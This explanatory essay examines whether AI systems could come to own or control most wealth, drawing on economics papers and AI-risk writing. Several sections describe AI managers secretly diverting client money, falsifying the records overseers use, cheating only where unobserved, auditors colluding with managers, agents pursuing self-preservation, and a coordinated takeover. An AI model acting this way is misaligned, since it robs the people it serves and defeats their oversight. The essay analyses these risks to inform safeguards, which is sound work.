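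People would still be richer in absolute terms at parity. Human wealth would be about 18 times its original size after 59 years, and more than 150,000 times after 245 years. But people would become less able to compete in bidding for land and anything else in fixed supply.

It is hard to see why AI systems would earn 18% for decades while people earned 8%. Trammell and Patel expect everyone with the same budget to get equally good investment advice from AI, so returns would differ mainly with the size of a fortune. People own the large fortunes at the start of this example, which suggests that they would earn the higher returns. To earn more, AI systems would need opportunities that people could not use, such as deals that close before a person can approve them. People could also create the gap by insisting on managing their own money. Those who delegated to loyal AI systems would earn 18%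 too, though a disloyal manager could divert some of it.

Trammell and Patel discuss a minimum spending rate as one way to stop heavy savers' wealth from outgrowing everyone else's. If the law made AI systems spend 3% of their wealth each year, the ratio in the example would stay at one thousandth as long as returns were equal. The ratio would rise if AI systems earned much higher returns. With an 18% return, they would still reach parity after about 94 years under a 5% spending rule, the rate that typically applies to American foundations.

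### Older theorems on patience and accurate beliefs

Economists studied this problem long before anyone applied it to AI. Robert Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium with Heterogeneous Households*, modeled an economy whose households differ in patience. He found that in the long run the most patient household owns all the capital and everyone else lives on wages. Suppose one household discounts the future at 2% a year and the others at 4%. The patient household keeps saving until capital is so plentiful that it returns only 2%. The others don't think a 2% return is worth waiting for, so they spend their savings until nothing is left.

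Becker's result depends on several conditions. Households live for ever, or care about their descendants as they do about themselves, and each has a fixed discount rate. They foresee future prices and cannot borrow against future wages. Each extra unit of capital also adds less than the one before. Full automation removes this last condition in Korinek and Suh's model, where the return on capital stays at A however much of it there is. Impatient owners then have no reason to run down their savings, and their wealth simply grows more slowly. Consumption, and in the long run wealth, grows at the rate

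(A − ρ − δ) / η

where ρ is the discount rate and η measures how strongly the owner prefers steady consumption to growing consumption. With Korinek and Suh's settings, a household that discounts at 4% a year grows its wealth at 18%. A perfectly patient AI system in the same economy would manage 20%, and it would need about 345 years to make up a thousandfold gap. Perfect patience would win eventually, but slowly.

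Lawrence Blume and David Easley's *Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992) models investors who all save the same fraction of their wealth and repeatedly bet on random events. Wealth ends up with whoever comes closest to maximising its expected growth rate, a strategy known as the Kelly rule. An investor with accurate beliefs who is too cautious can lose out to someone with worse beliefs whose bets happen to be closer to the rule. Trammell and Patel use the same logic when they put Kelly-like investors among those who would end up owning the capital.

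In *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), Blume and Easley let investors choose how much to save as well as what to buy. If all investors are equally patient, those with accurate beliefs survive and those who stay wrong lose everything, whatever their attitude to risk. When patience differs too, an investor's long-run prospects depend on

ln(β) − D

where β is the investor's discount factor (close to 1 for a patient investor) and D measures how far the investor's beliefs are from the true probabilities. Someone who thinks a fair coin lands heads 60% of the time has a D of about 0.02. If there is one toss a year, this mistake costs as much as discounting the future at two extra percentage points.

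Blume and Easley's result requires that investors can trade claims on every possible outcome. Without such markets, people with wrong beliefs can survive and even drive out the well informed, for example because their mistakes lead them to save more. The result also requires the economy's total resources to stay within fixed limits. An economy that grows for ever does not meet that condition, and attitudes to risk can again affect who survives.

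Both sets of results imply that an AI system with accurate forecasts and no impatience would do well if the law let it own capital. But people can buy forecasts from AI systems, and in the theorems the most patient and accurate owner does best, whether or not it is an AI system. A charitable trust that never spent its capital and took advice from a loyal AI system could keep pace. Most people would not save as such a trust does, so even if a human institution kept a large share of wealth, most households might lose theirs.

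### What the models take for granted

In February 2026 Kulveit objected that economists who write about AGI often assume the answers to the most important questions. He wrote that economic reasoning reduces a complicated world to about ten numbers and a few equations, and that the mathematics is usually right, so the conclusions depend almost entirely on what the author leaves out. He gave Trammell and Patel's essay as an example, arguing that AI systems might multiply like capital and act on their own like workers, in which case dividing the economy into capital and labour may no longer make sense. In *Dos Capital*, a response to the same essay, thezvi similarly complains that key assumptions in these debates often go unstated and are sometimes absurd.

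Kulveit illustrated the danger with an analysis that takes the usual view on ten questions. If each view has a 60% chance of being right, and a mistake on any of them would overturn the conclusion, the analysis holds in only 0.6% of cases. The arithmetic is correct if the questions are independent, but many are not. For example, if courts enforce human property rights, AI systems are less likely to own much. Also, not every mistake would overturn every conclusion. One reader of Kulveit's essay pointed out that forecasts of explosive growth or a shrinking labour share seem to hold even if some consumers are AI systems.

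That reader's point is the modellers' best defence. In Restrepo's model, the labour share falls to zero because compute outgrows the human workforce, no matter who owns the compute. Trammell and Patel can also say that they were open about their method, since they set out to explore what follows if one accepts Piketty's account of inequality and AI makes capital the source of growth. Kulveit accepts narrow models whose authors state where they apply, but he complains that the conclusions spread through summaries and social media posts without those conditions.

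The defence does not cover the claim that the returns would go to people. That claim is built into Korinek and Suh's model, and Trammell and Patel reach it by treating AI systems as people's property. Growiec and colleagues show that an economist can drop the assumption by adding one parameter to a standard model. Predicting its value would require knowing how much of their earnings AI systems could keep, who would decide how to reinvest those earnings, and whether human owners would earn less on their own capital.

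## Whether human owners keep the returns if their AI systems are not loyal

Most shareholders cannot predict which companies will do well next year, but they can leave that to someone else. Pension funds and rich families give money to venture capitalists, who invest it in young companies and later return the proceeds minus a fee. Davidson expects people to use AI systems in the same way. In a reply under *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he wrote that it would take "fairly egregious misalignment" for this arrangement to fail, meaning AI systems whose aims differ badly from those of the people they work for.

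### Investing through AI

The argument starts from the fact that people own nearly all property. An AI system has an advantage over an unaided person, but not over a person with an equally capable AI system. If an AI system found a way to earn 18% a year for itself, an equally capable system could earn 18% for a human client, who would not have to understand the method. AI researchers call this strategy-stealing, because owners keep their position by copying whatever works best for their rivals. If people hold 99% of all wealth, AI systems working for themselves hold 1%, and both groups invest and spend alike, people should on average still hold 99% decades later.

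Someone answering Davidson on Kulveit's behalf objected that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good the advice they received. A reader replied that AI systems would be at least as restricted by such rules. That seems right, and it implies that the gains would go to whichever people were legally allowed to invest.

Parts of the argument hold even if AI systems are disloyal. People would still start with nearly all the property, legally own it, and be able to hire the most capable system on the market. But to keep the returns, they would also need that system to recommend the best investments it knew of, report the returns accurately, and give the money back on request. A system that kept its best investments for an account it controlled might earn 18% there and 8% for its clients, who might never learn that 18% was possible.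 In the earlier example, a gap that large let AI systems close a thousandfold difference in wealth in 59 years.

### How agents come to earn extra

Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The principal delegates a task, and the agent performs it. An agent may know things the principal does not, such as what a company is worth (hidden information). It may also do things the principal cannot see, such as sending business to a friend (hidden action). Principals can watch more closely, but monitoring costs money, and a principal who checks every decision saves little by delegating.

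Suppose a human fund manager could steal $100,000 with a 10% chance of being caught, and would lose both the money and her job if caught. On average, she gains by stealing unless the job is worth at least $900,000 more to her than her next best option. At that value, a 10% chance of losing the job offsets a 90% chance of keeping the $100,000. An owner who cannot monitor her any better may have to pay that premium to keep her honest. The premium is an agency rent, an economic rent that an agent earns because the principal cannot see everything. If monitoring caught half of all thefts, a premium of $100,000 would be enough.

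The economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Paul Christiano disagree about how dangerous AI is, but they agree that agency rents are what could make AI systems rich. Alexis Carlier and Davidson quote both in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*. Hanson compares AI systems to slaves, who lost most of their earnings above subsistence to their owners. Christiano says computers will not get rich just by becoming smarter.

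AI systems probably won't receive wages, so Carlier and Davidson suggest that an AI system's agency rent might be extra compute that it uses for its own purposes. If its operator switches it off after each task, it will have difficulty carrying anything over to the next. They expect agency rents to rise if tasks become more complex or monitoring becomes harder, and to fall if cheap copying makes agents compete. They first wrote that agents would inevitably earn such rents, but changed this to "could" after a reader pointed to a model in which the principal makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and the agent gets nothing extra.

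Hanson doubts that more capable agents are worse for their principals. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, he imagines a twelve-year-old who has to choose people to manage a fortune or a kingdom, and argues that it is far from obvious that the child does worse by choosing smarter ones. Economists typically assume in their models that agents reason perfectly, and the agency rents in those models are still only modest.

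Carlier and Davidson answer that those models mostly assume the principal is as clever as the agent. After a long search and conversations with specialists, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, which rules out unpleasant surprises. Hanson's example also allows for the child to get richer under a brilliant minister while the minister gets richer faster.

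Shareholders have owned large companies they barely control for about a century. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means studied the 200 largest American companies outside finance. They classed 44% of them, with 58% of the group's wealth, as controlled by their managers, because no shareholder held enough stock to overrule management. Shareholders still collected dividends, so losing control does not by itself mean losing the returns. But those managers answered to courts, auditors and rival investors who were about as clever as they were. If AI managers became far more capable than people, only other AI systems could check them as well as people check human managers.

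### Watching an AI manager

In some ways an AI manager is easier to monitor than a human one. The owner can record every message and trade, and block payments above a certain size. The owner can also copy the system, run it through the same decision a thousand times and stage opportunities to steal, which no human manager would tolerate. A second AI system can read all the records for the price of the compute. Earlier legal scholars thought such monitoring unnecessary. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, cites one who wrote that computers "do not embezzle", and points out that such remarks came decades before the present technology.

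Kolt doubts that the usual remedies for disloyal agents would work on AI. Financial rewards might not change how an AI agent does its task. Monitoring might fail if the agent acts very quickly, on a large scale or in ways people find hard to interpret. It is also unclear how anyone would fine or shame an AI agent. The fund manager behaves because she has a $900,000 premium to lose, but an AI system has no salary. Its owner can threaten to shut it down or retrain it, but that deters only a system whose goals give it a reason to avoid either.

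Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, describes AI systems that learn to falsify the records people use to judge them. He thinks it is unclear whether retraining a system by punishing the cheating people discover would teach it to stop cheating or to cheat only where nobody will notice. A system that learned to cheat only where nobody will notice could also pass a staged theft if it recognised the test.

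AI auditors help only if they do not side with the manager. Hanson lists conditions that make agents harder to control, including being unique and being able to coordinate easily. Copying makes an AI manager less unique, so an owner can replace it without losing any skill. But if the auditor is a copy of the manager, the two may share aims and cooperate easily. An auditor from a different developer would be safer, though perhaps not if both developers trained their systems in similar ways.

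There is already some evidence of disloyalty. In an experiment that one of them described under Hanson's post, Phelps and Ranson (2023) found that agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principal's objectives in a simple online shopping task. Those models are now very old, but *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) refers to more recent evidence that AI agents acquire goals of their own, such as self-preservation, and will deceive people to pursue them. In 2026 AI developers also disclosed several cases in which their agents had exceeded their limits. These cases are relevant to whether AI systems are loyal, but they provide very little evidence about whether such systems could earn money lawfully, because an agent that breaks into a computer has not shown that it can sell anything.

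### How a small leak compounds

Disloyal managers would not have to take much at a time. Suppose people's wealth starts at 100 and earns 8% a year, and the owners spend 3% of it each year. Their AI managers secretly divert another 1% a year into a pot, which also earns 8% and from which they spend nothing. Then

owners' wealth next year = 1.04 × owners' wealth

pot next year = 1.08 × pot + 0.01 × owners' wealth

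After t years, the pot divided by the owners' wealth is

0.25 × [(1.08/1.04)^t − 1]

This ratio reaches 1 when (1.08/1.04)^t = 5, which takes about 43 years.

| Year | Owners' wealth | Diverted pot | Owners' wealth if nobody diverted anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 10 | 148 | 17 | 163 |
| 20 | 219 | 62 | 265 |
| 30 | 324 | 170 | 432 |
| 43 | 540 | 549 | 815 |

The managers take only about 110 units from the owners over the 43 years. The other 439 units are returns on what they took earlier. The owners still end up more than five times as rich as they began, so they may not suspect anything.

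Hanson's view that agency rents stay modest is compatible with this outcome. He thinks it plausible that agents' gains grow roughly in proportion to the activity they manage, as a steady 1% does. Carlier and Davidson point out that principal-agent models measure how much an agent can extract, not what it does with the money. In this example, the size of the share taken matters less than the fact that the money is never spent. A human manager who took 1% would probably spend some of it, on a house for example, and would leave the rest to heirs.

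### What audits, rival managers and theft law would change

Audits protect owners better by recovering past losses than by only reducing new ones. Cutting the diversion from 1% to 0.1% of assets a year less than triples the time before the diverted pot overtakes the owners' wealth, from 43 years to 119. If the managers still diverted 1% a year but auditors found and returned more than 2.5% of the pot each year, the pot would never overtake the owners' wealth. If the auditors returned 5% a year, the pot would level off at about 36% of the owners' wealth. Recovery requires loyal auditors who can find the pot.

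Competition would help if owners could tell honest managers from dishonest ones. In the example, an honest manager returns 8% and a dishonest one 7%. Suppose luck typically shifts the difference between two managers' annual results by 3 percentage points. To be reasonably confident that a one-point gap was real, an owner would need about (2 × 3/1)² = 36 years of results, which is nearly as long as it takes the pot to overtake. If 36 owners with similar accounts pooled their records, they could learn as much in one year, provided luck affected each account independently. But comparing managers would not reveal the diversion if they all diverted the same 1%.

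Diverting a client's money is generally unlawful, so the diverted money is not wealth that AI systems have accumulated lawfully, and its owners would usually have a legal claim to recover it. The example therefore doesn't weaken the legal argument for a limit, but it does show how AI systems could still come to control half of all wealth. Without an account of its own, an AI system would have to hide the money in a company or with a cooperative person, and a court could act against either.

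Kolt describes the duties of human agents under US common law. They may not profit personally from the principal's business or use the principal's property for their own purposes, and they must disclose what the principal would want to know. But under the standard summary of that law, a computer program is a tool of whoever uses it, not an agent, so it owes no such duties. Carlier and Davidson expect people to stop using AI systems promptly if nobody could enforce agreements with the systems. One reader doubted that people would notice so quickly. The example gives some support to this doubt, because its owners get richer every year.

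Theft law is less useful when the AI system stays within its instructions. Kolt imagines a user who gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction leaves open which site to use, what to sell and how to find customers. An agent with that much discretion could overspend slightly on computing or on suppliers it prefers, and nobody could easily show that it had broken a rule.

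### Whether everyone could lose power if AI is loyal

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson thinks gradual disempowerment requires either that AI is disloyal or that some people keep their power while most lose it. He guesses that a world where AI is loyal and everyone still loses power is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He argues that if the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies had truthful AI advisers, the advisers would warn them that they were about to lose everything, and such a small group should be able to agree on a way out.

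An AI system can also be disloyal to its user and loyal to someone else. Kolt notes that private companies build the most advanced agents, and that by default these agents do not show their users the single-minded loyalty the law expects of a human agent. If such an agent steered its users' savings into its developer's products, the users would become poorer and the developer's shareholders richer. That would concentrate wealth among people without giving AI systems any.

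Davidson thinks slight disloyalty may not last long, because people would set millions of AI systems to work on making AI more loyal. If those systems were loyal enough to make an honest effort, each generation would be better than the one before. If they were disloyal enough to sabotage the work, the danger would be a deliberate bid for power rather than a gradual drift. The 43-year example requires managers to remain dishonest enough to take 1%, but not enough to take everything, for decades. He accepts that this could happen if loyalty is hard to specify, or becomes harder to achieve as AI systems take on more complicated work.

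Davidson also tried to make the best case against his own position. In his scenario, about 20 companies build leading AI systems, and people gradually accept that the systems spend some of what they earn on their own projects. Eventually, anyone who wants to stay competitive has to use systems that divert more than 99% of the value to their own ends. He found the scenario coherent and more convincing than he had expected, but still thought change on that scale was unlikely.

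Owners might knowingly choose a disloyal manager if it were much more capable. Suppose a loyal system earns 8% a year, while a disloyal one earns 30% and keeps 20 percentage points. The disloyal system's client still gets 10%, and so ends up richer than the loyal system's client. If clients spend 3% of their wealth each year and the disloyal system reinvests its share at 30%, it becomes richer than its clients within four years. One of Kulveit's co-authors expects trade-offs of this kind, in which researchers know how to build safe AI but competition keeps people from using it. The co-author also imagined leaders accepting a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which their AI systems can do whatever the systems want.

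### AI that serves an institution faithfully

Kulveit says his argument does not need disloyal AI, and by loyal he means that a system does what its developer wants and approves. He gives the example of an "Ultimate Foundation for Scientific Progress". A wealthy philanthropist sets up an organisation to advance science and puts AI systems in charge, because people would be less reliable guardians. The foundation keeps the rights to its discoveries and reinvests the income. If the founder later changes his mind, neither he nor anyone else has a say in how the foundation spends its money. Nobody receives the income, even though no AI system has disobeyed or deceived anyone.

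Gifts compound in the same way as stolen money. If people gave 0.1% of their wealth to such foundations each year, and the foundations earned 8% and spent nothing on outside purposes, their assets would overtake everyone else's after 119 years, as in the case of the smaller leak. The owners would have consented to these transfers, which would be lawful wherever the rules on trusts and foundations allowed them. Gifts therefore challenge the human-ownership argument more directly than embezzlement does. The foundation would still formally count as a human creation, and Kulveit says that Trammell and Patel's accounting treats any pool of capital that people set in motion as serving people.

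The example shows that loyalty to a founder's instructions does not guarantee a human beneficiary, but it is not evidence that many people would give their money away on such terms. Most owners want to spend their wealth or leave it to their children. A foundation that publishes its discoveries could also benefit people who own no part of it, and legislatures could require foundations to pay out money or keep human trustees.

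Kulveit extends the point to governments in his comments under Davidson's notes. He expects a government's AI systems to serve the state in general, with officials merely approving what the systems propose. Davidson asked why the officials would not foresee this and change the systems' goals. Kulveit had already argued that AI systems that obeyed one person, such as the president, would turn a republic into a personal dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would resist. Davidson's question is harder to answer in the case of the foundation's founder, who could choose to keep a right to dismiss the managers.

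In rough notes, Davidson suggests a possible safeguard in which the state gives everyone some capital, requires them to invest it and lets them spend only the interest. People could not give the capital away, and they would have an income without asking the government for more each year. They would still depend on whoever managed the investments. As someone wrote in reply to the notes, a person who loses their savings but can work does not starve, while a pensioner who loses their pension might.

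### Taking control without getting rich

Some writers on AI takeover think AI systems could take control without legal title to wealth or a 43-year head start. Christiano describes a world in which AI systems run warehouses, data centres and most investment firms, and also do most of the work of monitoring other AI systems and enforcing the law. He thinks that if all of them turned against people at once, they would probably succeed. He believes this would be true even in the futures he hopes for, in which the systems would not want to do so. Money plays almost no part in this account, because the systems already operate the equipment that money would buy.

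In an earlier essay, which Hanson quotes at length, Christiano does give wealth a role. In his scenario, some AI systems seek influence, accumulate it gradually by ordinary means and eventually stop cooperating. An automated company, for instance, "may just take the money and run." Hanson read this as a prediction of enormous agency rents. Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that he expected rents of the usual size, and that the real loss would come later, when AI systems used what they had accumulated.

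As Hanson recalls their debates, the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky feared a much faster route, in which a small, little-known AI system could improve itself and take over the world within a weekend. Such a system would have no time to earn or invest. Hanson objected that most innovation has come in small steps across many industries and places, so he did not expect any single project to get so far ahead. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) lists skills that bring power when advanced, including scientific research, military and political strategy, engineering and persuasion. An AI system could use any of them on behalf of an owner who held title to everything.

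If these writers are right, keeping AI systems poor would not keep people safe. Low AI wages and a ban on AI property would still remove one slow route to power and make it harder for AI systems to hire people or buy equipment openly. But a takeover by force would not show that AI systems could have grown rich lawfully, because it would override property law.

### Whether people would stand by

Both the 1% leak and the growing foundations assume that people do nothing for decades. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises gradual accounts, including Kulveit and colleagues', for this kind of assumption. He argues that they extend current trends without specifying the social processes that would continue or stop those trends. In these accounts, feedback only makes things worse and societies slide towards catastrophe without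 serious opposition, although many movements in history have resisted or redirected new technology.

Jedlička's example of a bank run shows how quickly owners might react. If customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if its finances were sound. Similarly, a few proven cases of theft by AI managers could lead owners to pull their money out of AI-run funds everywhere, long before any pot reached half of all wealth. Davidson also expects people to respond to gradual disempowerment as they see it happening.

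This is a good objection to treating 43 years as a forecast, but a weaker one to the possibility that it could happen. Owners can only react to a leak they know about, and the owners in the example grow richer the whole time. They might also hesitate to dismiss managers whose work they could no longer do themselves. Jedlička does not estimate how strong the opposition would be. He also does not claim that it would end well, because he expects fear of advanced AI to cause serious conflict of its own.

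## Whether AI income needs human customers

AI managers who diverted money, or foundations that reinvested it, would need profitable investments. According to the demand argument, human demand limits these investments because firms ultimately sell to people. If so, AI systems could never earn more in total than people are willing and able to spend.

### Purchasing power and purpose

One version of the argument is that people would still want things but no longer have the money to buy them. *When AIs become consumers*, an essay on the website of the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff, says that even Henry Ford understood that his workers had to earn enough to buy a Ford, and asks who would buy AI services if nobody had a job. An opinion article on illuminem, a sustainability website, argues that output can grow faster than wages for a few years, "but not indefinitely".

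Another version of the argument is that goods nobody ultimately wants are worthless, however much money people have, so nobody will keep paying to make them. *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (2026) turns this idea into a design rule that AI running an automated economy should aim at the goods people buy, weighted by price, and give no weight to goods that firms only sell to each other. The rule builds on the work of the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich, who showed that central planning of this kind is essentially equivalent to a market of profit-seeking firms. But a rule about what an economy should produce does not stop one firm from selling steel to another.

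A basic income would help sellers whose customers could no longer afford to buy, but not sellers whose customers already had everything they wanted.

The economist Alex Imas combines both versions in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*. Workers spend most or all of their income, while rich owners of capital may already have most of what they want. If AI moves income from workers to owners, consumption can fall, and Imas finds conditions under which the economy shrinks. He considers each condition, taken individually, not too far-fetched. Suppose workers would spend 95% of any extra income and owners 40%. Moving 100 units of income from workers to owners then cuts consumption by 55. Whether total spending falls depends on what the owners do with the 55 units no longer consumed.

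### Why accounting sets no ceiling

In an economy without a government or foreign trade,

total income = consumption + investment

where investment is spending on machines, buildings and other things that will be used to produce more. A firm that sells a robot to a factory gets paid just like a firm that sells a sandwich to a commuter. If the owners spend their 55 units on data centres, builders and chip makers receive what shopkeepers lost. The equation holds whether consumption is 90% of the total or 10%, so it puts no ceiling on what firms can earn from each other.

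The equation also does not show that the owners will invest. An owner who expects no customers will not build a data centre, and if most owners expect none, spending and income fall together. Since many investors' customers would be other investors, optimism or pessimism could be self-fulfilling.

Growth models are little help here because they usually assume there is enough demand to buy everything the economy produces. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) acknowledges that its model economy always produces as much as it can, which rules out a recession caused by job losses, "arguably the outcome the displacement literature fears most". Such a recession could badly hurt AI earnings, perhaps for years, but it would not limit them permanently, because spending could recover through investment even if wages did not.

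### An economy that buys its own output

The mathematician John von Neumann (1945), in *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*, worked out how an economy could grow with no consumption beyond upkeep. He had first presented the model at Princeton in 1932. Firms make goods out of other goods, often in a circle, so that the first good goes into the second and the second into the first. Each process uses up some goods and delivers others a year later. Von Neumann looked for a state in which everything grows by the same factor, α, each year:

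α × amount of each good used ≤ amount produced

β × cost of each process's inputs ≥ value of its output

Here β is one plus the interest rate. The first condition means that the economy cannot use more of a good than it has made, and if some is left over, the good's price falls to zero. The second means that no process earns more than the interest rate, and firms abandon any that earns less.

Von Neumann proved that a solution always exists and that α equals β. The economy therefore grows at the rate of interest, which is also the fastest growth its technology allows. Competition removes every profit above interest, as it does for the AI bookkeepers, but this economy keeps growing because the interest goes back into production.

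In the model, human consumption appears only as a production cost. Workers need food just as furnaces need coal, and all income above the necessities of life is reinvested. *Notes on Economic Growth and Price Equilibrium* (Peskin, 2019) points out that the model does not distinguish between producers and consumers.

Suppose a robot produces 1.2 truckloads of steel in a year of mining and smelting, then wears out. One truckload of steel is enough to make 1.2 robots. A robot and a truckload each cost 1 unit, and the two firms that make them start with 25 of each, worth 50 in total. After a year they have 30 of each, which they sell to each other. People elsewhere in the economy still consume 100 units' worth of goods a year.

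| Year | Sales between the two machine firms | Surplus over the previous year's stock | Human consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 72 | 12 | 100 |
| 3 | 86 | 14 | 100 |
| 4 | 104 | 17 | 100 |
| 14 | 642 | 107 | 100 |

Sales within the machine sector pass human consumption in the fourth year, although nobody outside the sector has bought a robot or any steel. The sector's surplus, which is closer to income than sales are, does not pass human consumption until the fourteenth year. If a truckload of steel made only 0.8 robots, the sector would shrink by about 2% a year even if it reinvested everything it produced.

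The example makes the same generous assumption as von Neumann, that natural resources and labour can expand without limit. *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) explains that the goods with the lowest feasible growth factor are the bottlenecks for the whole system. If making steel also required electricity, and the supply of electricity grew by 3% a year, the machine sector could not grow by 20% a year for long. If the sector grew by 3% a year from the start, its sales would pass human consumption in the 24th year.

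An economy can still serve people even if, for a long time, most of its machines are built to build other machines. According to *Typical properties of optimal growth in the Von Neumann expanding model*, economists have proved "turnpike theorems" about economies whose planners value consumption. These theorems show that, under fairly general conditions, the best path coincides with the path of fastest growth after an initial period.

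### The ascended economy and the production web

In *Ascended Economy?*, a 2016 post on Slate Star Codex, the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander imagined an economy that runs permanently without human customers. In his example, a company that makes batteries for electric cars replaces its inventor, workers and chief executive with software and robots, because each change raises profits. Then an investment fund run by an algorithm buys the company. Finally, the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies, instead of into family cars. If this happened everywhere, the economy would show all the usual signs of growth without benefiting anyone.

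The robots and steel in the example above come from Alexander's post, in which a steel company and a mining-robot company trade only with each other. He said he did not know whether a whole economy could form such a loop, but gave reasons to doubt it. The first companies have to sell to people, and the next ones to those companies. A loop without human customers could therefore start only by accident or if someone rich paid for it, and he saw no reason why anyone would. He also thought people should be the "stockholders of last resort", since any chain of companies that own other companies has to end with a person, though he added "is this right?" in brackets.

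This history explains how companies start but not whom they sell to later. A steelworks built to supply carmakers can switch to robot makers as soon as they pay more. Alexander himself worried about long chains of suppliers in which each company wants something slightly different from what its customer needs. If each of a hundred companies passed on 99% of the purpose it received, only about 37% of the original would survive. But this assumes that nobody corrects the errors, and a supplier that makes the wrong thing usually loses the order. He also gives a real-life example of an accidental loop, in which two pricing algorithms pushed the asking price of a book about fly genetics to more than $20 million. This evidence is also weak, because an asking price can rise without a sale.

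In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, AI safety researcher Andrew Critch described how companies could stop depending on human customers without any accident. In his story, companies adopt software that does the work of managers, and those that refuse fall behind. Highly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities begin to trade mostly with each other because they negotiate faster than anyone else. They form a "production web" that can run without input from any company outside it. They switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and regulators can no longer track their payments. Even the companies' boards cannot tell whether the companies still serve people.

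People remain customers for most of Critch's story. The web of companies sells them so many cheap goods that it is hard to bring a legal case against it, because the test in competition law is whether consumers are worse off. But the companies depend on these sales less and less.

In Critch's story, shareholders who want money to spend let their companies maximise production instead because the companies' real objectives are hidden in large networks of parameters, which were tuned on whatever was good for business in the early years. The story therefore relies on AI systems that are not loyal, whereas the example of the robot and steel firms requires only owners who reinvest.

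Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, model how disloyalty of this kind could spread through ordinary competition. As Hadfield and Koh summarise it in *An Economy of AI Agents*, AI can make either consumer goods or copies of itself. Some "mutant" machines tend to multiply faster than they should, and if firms cannot reliably tell them apart from properly working ones, prices no longer direct resources to where they are most useful. For example, if mutants start as 1% of machines and each leaves 1.05 copies for every one that an ordinary machine leaves, they make up about 57% after 100 generations. Ely and Szentes therefore emphasise transparency, since a firm that could spot the mutants would stop buying them.

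### What people would still supply

Critch's manufacturers need raw materials, a place to build, electricity and a few 3D printers to start with. People own most of the world's land and power stations, and they will want something in return. A machine sector that buys from people has to sell to them as well, much as a country pays for its imports with exports.

Suppose the machine sector spends 5% of its sales revenue on purchases from people. When its sales reach 1,000 units, it has to sell only 50 to people to cover those purchases. If people never want more than 100 units of what the machines make, the sector's sales cannot pass 2,000, which the sector in the example would reach in its 21st year. This ceiling depends on how much the sector buys from people, not on how much it produces. At 1% instead of 5%, it would be 10,000. The ceiling disappears if people accept shares in the machine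 firms as payment, although they would then own part of the sector, or if AI-run firms come to own the land and power stations.

The example also assumes that robots keep their price relative to the things people consume. If nobody outside the sector had any use for more robots, that price might fall. If it fell by about 17% a year, the sector's sales, measured in bread, would stop growing even as it made more robots. Similarly, someone with a huge stock of steel cannot trade it for a farm if the farm's owner doesn't want steel and knows nobody who does. This seems to be the most defensible form of the demand argument, because a falling price would limit what AI systems could buy from people even if it did not limit what they could make.

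Governments supply permits and enforce contracts. Alexander suggested that an automated ride-hailing service could take payment in bitcoin and offer a bounty to anyone who supplied the computing power, so that a government could not close it down without arresting every driver and passenger. A mine or a data centre is much easier to find, and wealth earned by defying a ban would not be lawful. A mine that took digital currency would still need a government to remove trespassers. Critch describes another way governments could lose control, in which countries with looser rules attract automated companies and boom, while stricter ones relax their rules or fall behind. Companies could then get permits more easily without breaking any law.

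The owners also have to forgo dividends. In 1960 the economist Michio Morishima added consumption to von Neumann's model. HET Website's *Von Neumann System with Consumption* explains that his capitalists spend part of their profits on themselves and reinvest the rest. If the owners of the machine sector spent half of its surplus, it would grow by 10% a year instead of 20%. With their spending added to human consumption, internal sales would overtake that total in the ninth year instead of the fourth. In the long run those sales would approach eleven times human consumption and stay at that ratio, because payouts would grow as fast as the machine sector. Regular dividends would therefore limit the sector's share of the economy but not its size, which would stop growing only if the owners took out the whole surplus.

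*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* shows how much depends on whether owners spend or reinvest their income. In its model, a foreign owner eventually buys the country's entire capital stock, but the model has no foreign trade, so the owner can only use the income to buy more domestic assets. The paper calls this the "fully-reinvested pole" and warns against treating it as a central estimate. Most human owners save so that they or their heirs can spend the money later, which gives the demand argument some force as long as people decide what happens to the surplus.

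### AI systems as customers

Kulveit argues that AI systems could also be final customers if they have money and goals of their own. For example, a system with the goal of proving theorems might buy a data centre solely for that purpose.

Korinek took a similar view in 2018. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, treats people and machines alike. Both absorb spending to maintain, improve or multiply themselves, and both supply work. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," he says in Darden's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, "but the basic economic function is the same." In his model

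spending on people + spending on machines = output

and output depends on human work, machine work and something nobody can make more of, such as land or energy. While machines are unproductive, supporting more of them means supporting fewer people. Once they are productive enough, more machines can also support more people. An economy that consists only of machines is feasible too, and Korinek notes that the machines would not have to be conscious. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, which summarises one of his later talks, draws the conclusion that the economy does not need people.

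AI income without human customers is feasible, but not necessarily likely. In Korinek's model, the division of resources depends on what each side owns at the start, how productive and patient it is, and whether it takes things by force or manipulation. An AI system needs money before it can be a customer, and Kulveit's point does not cover where that money would come from. A system with no wants beyond its job would buy only what the job required. Import AI's *Into the mist* (2026) asks what will happen when AI agents have their own currency and start paying people to do tasks.

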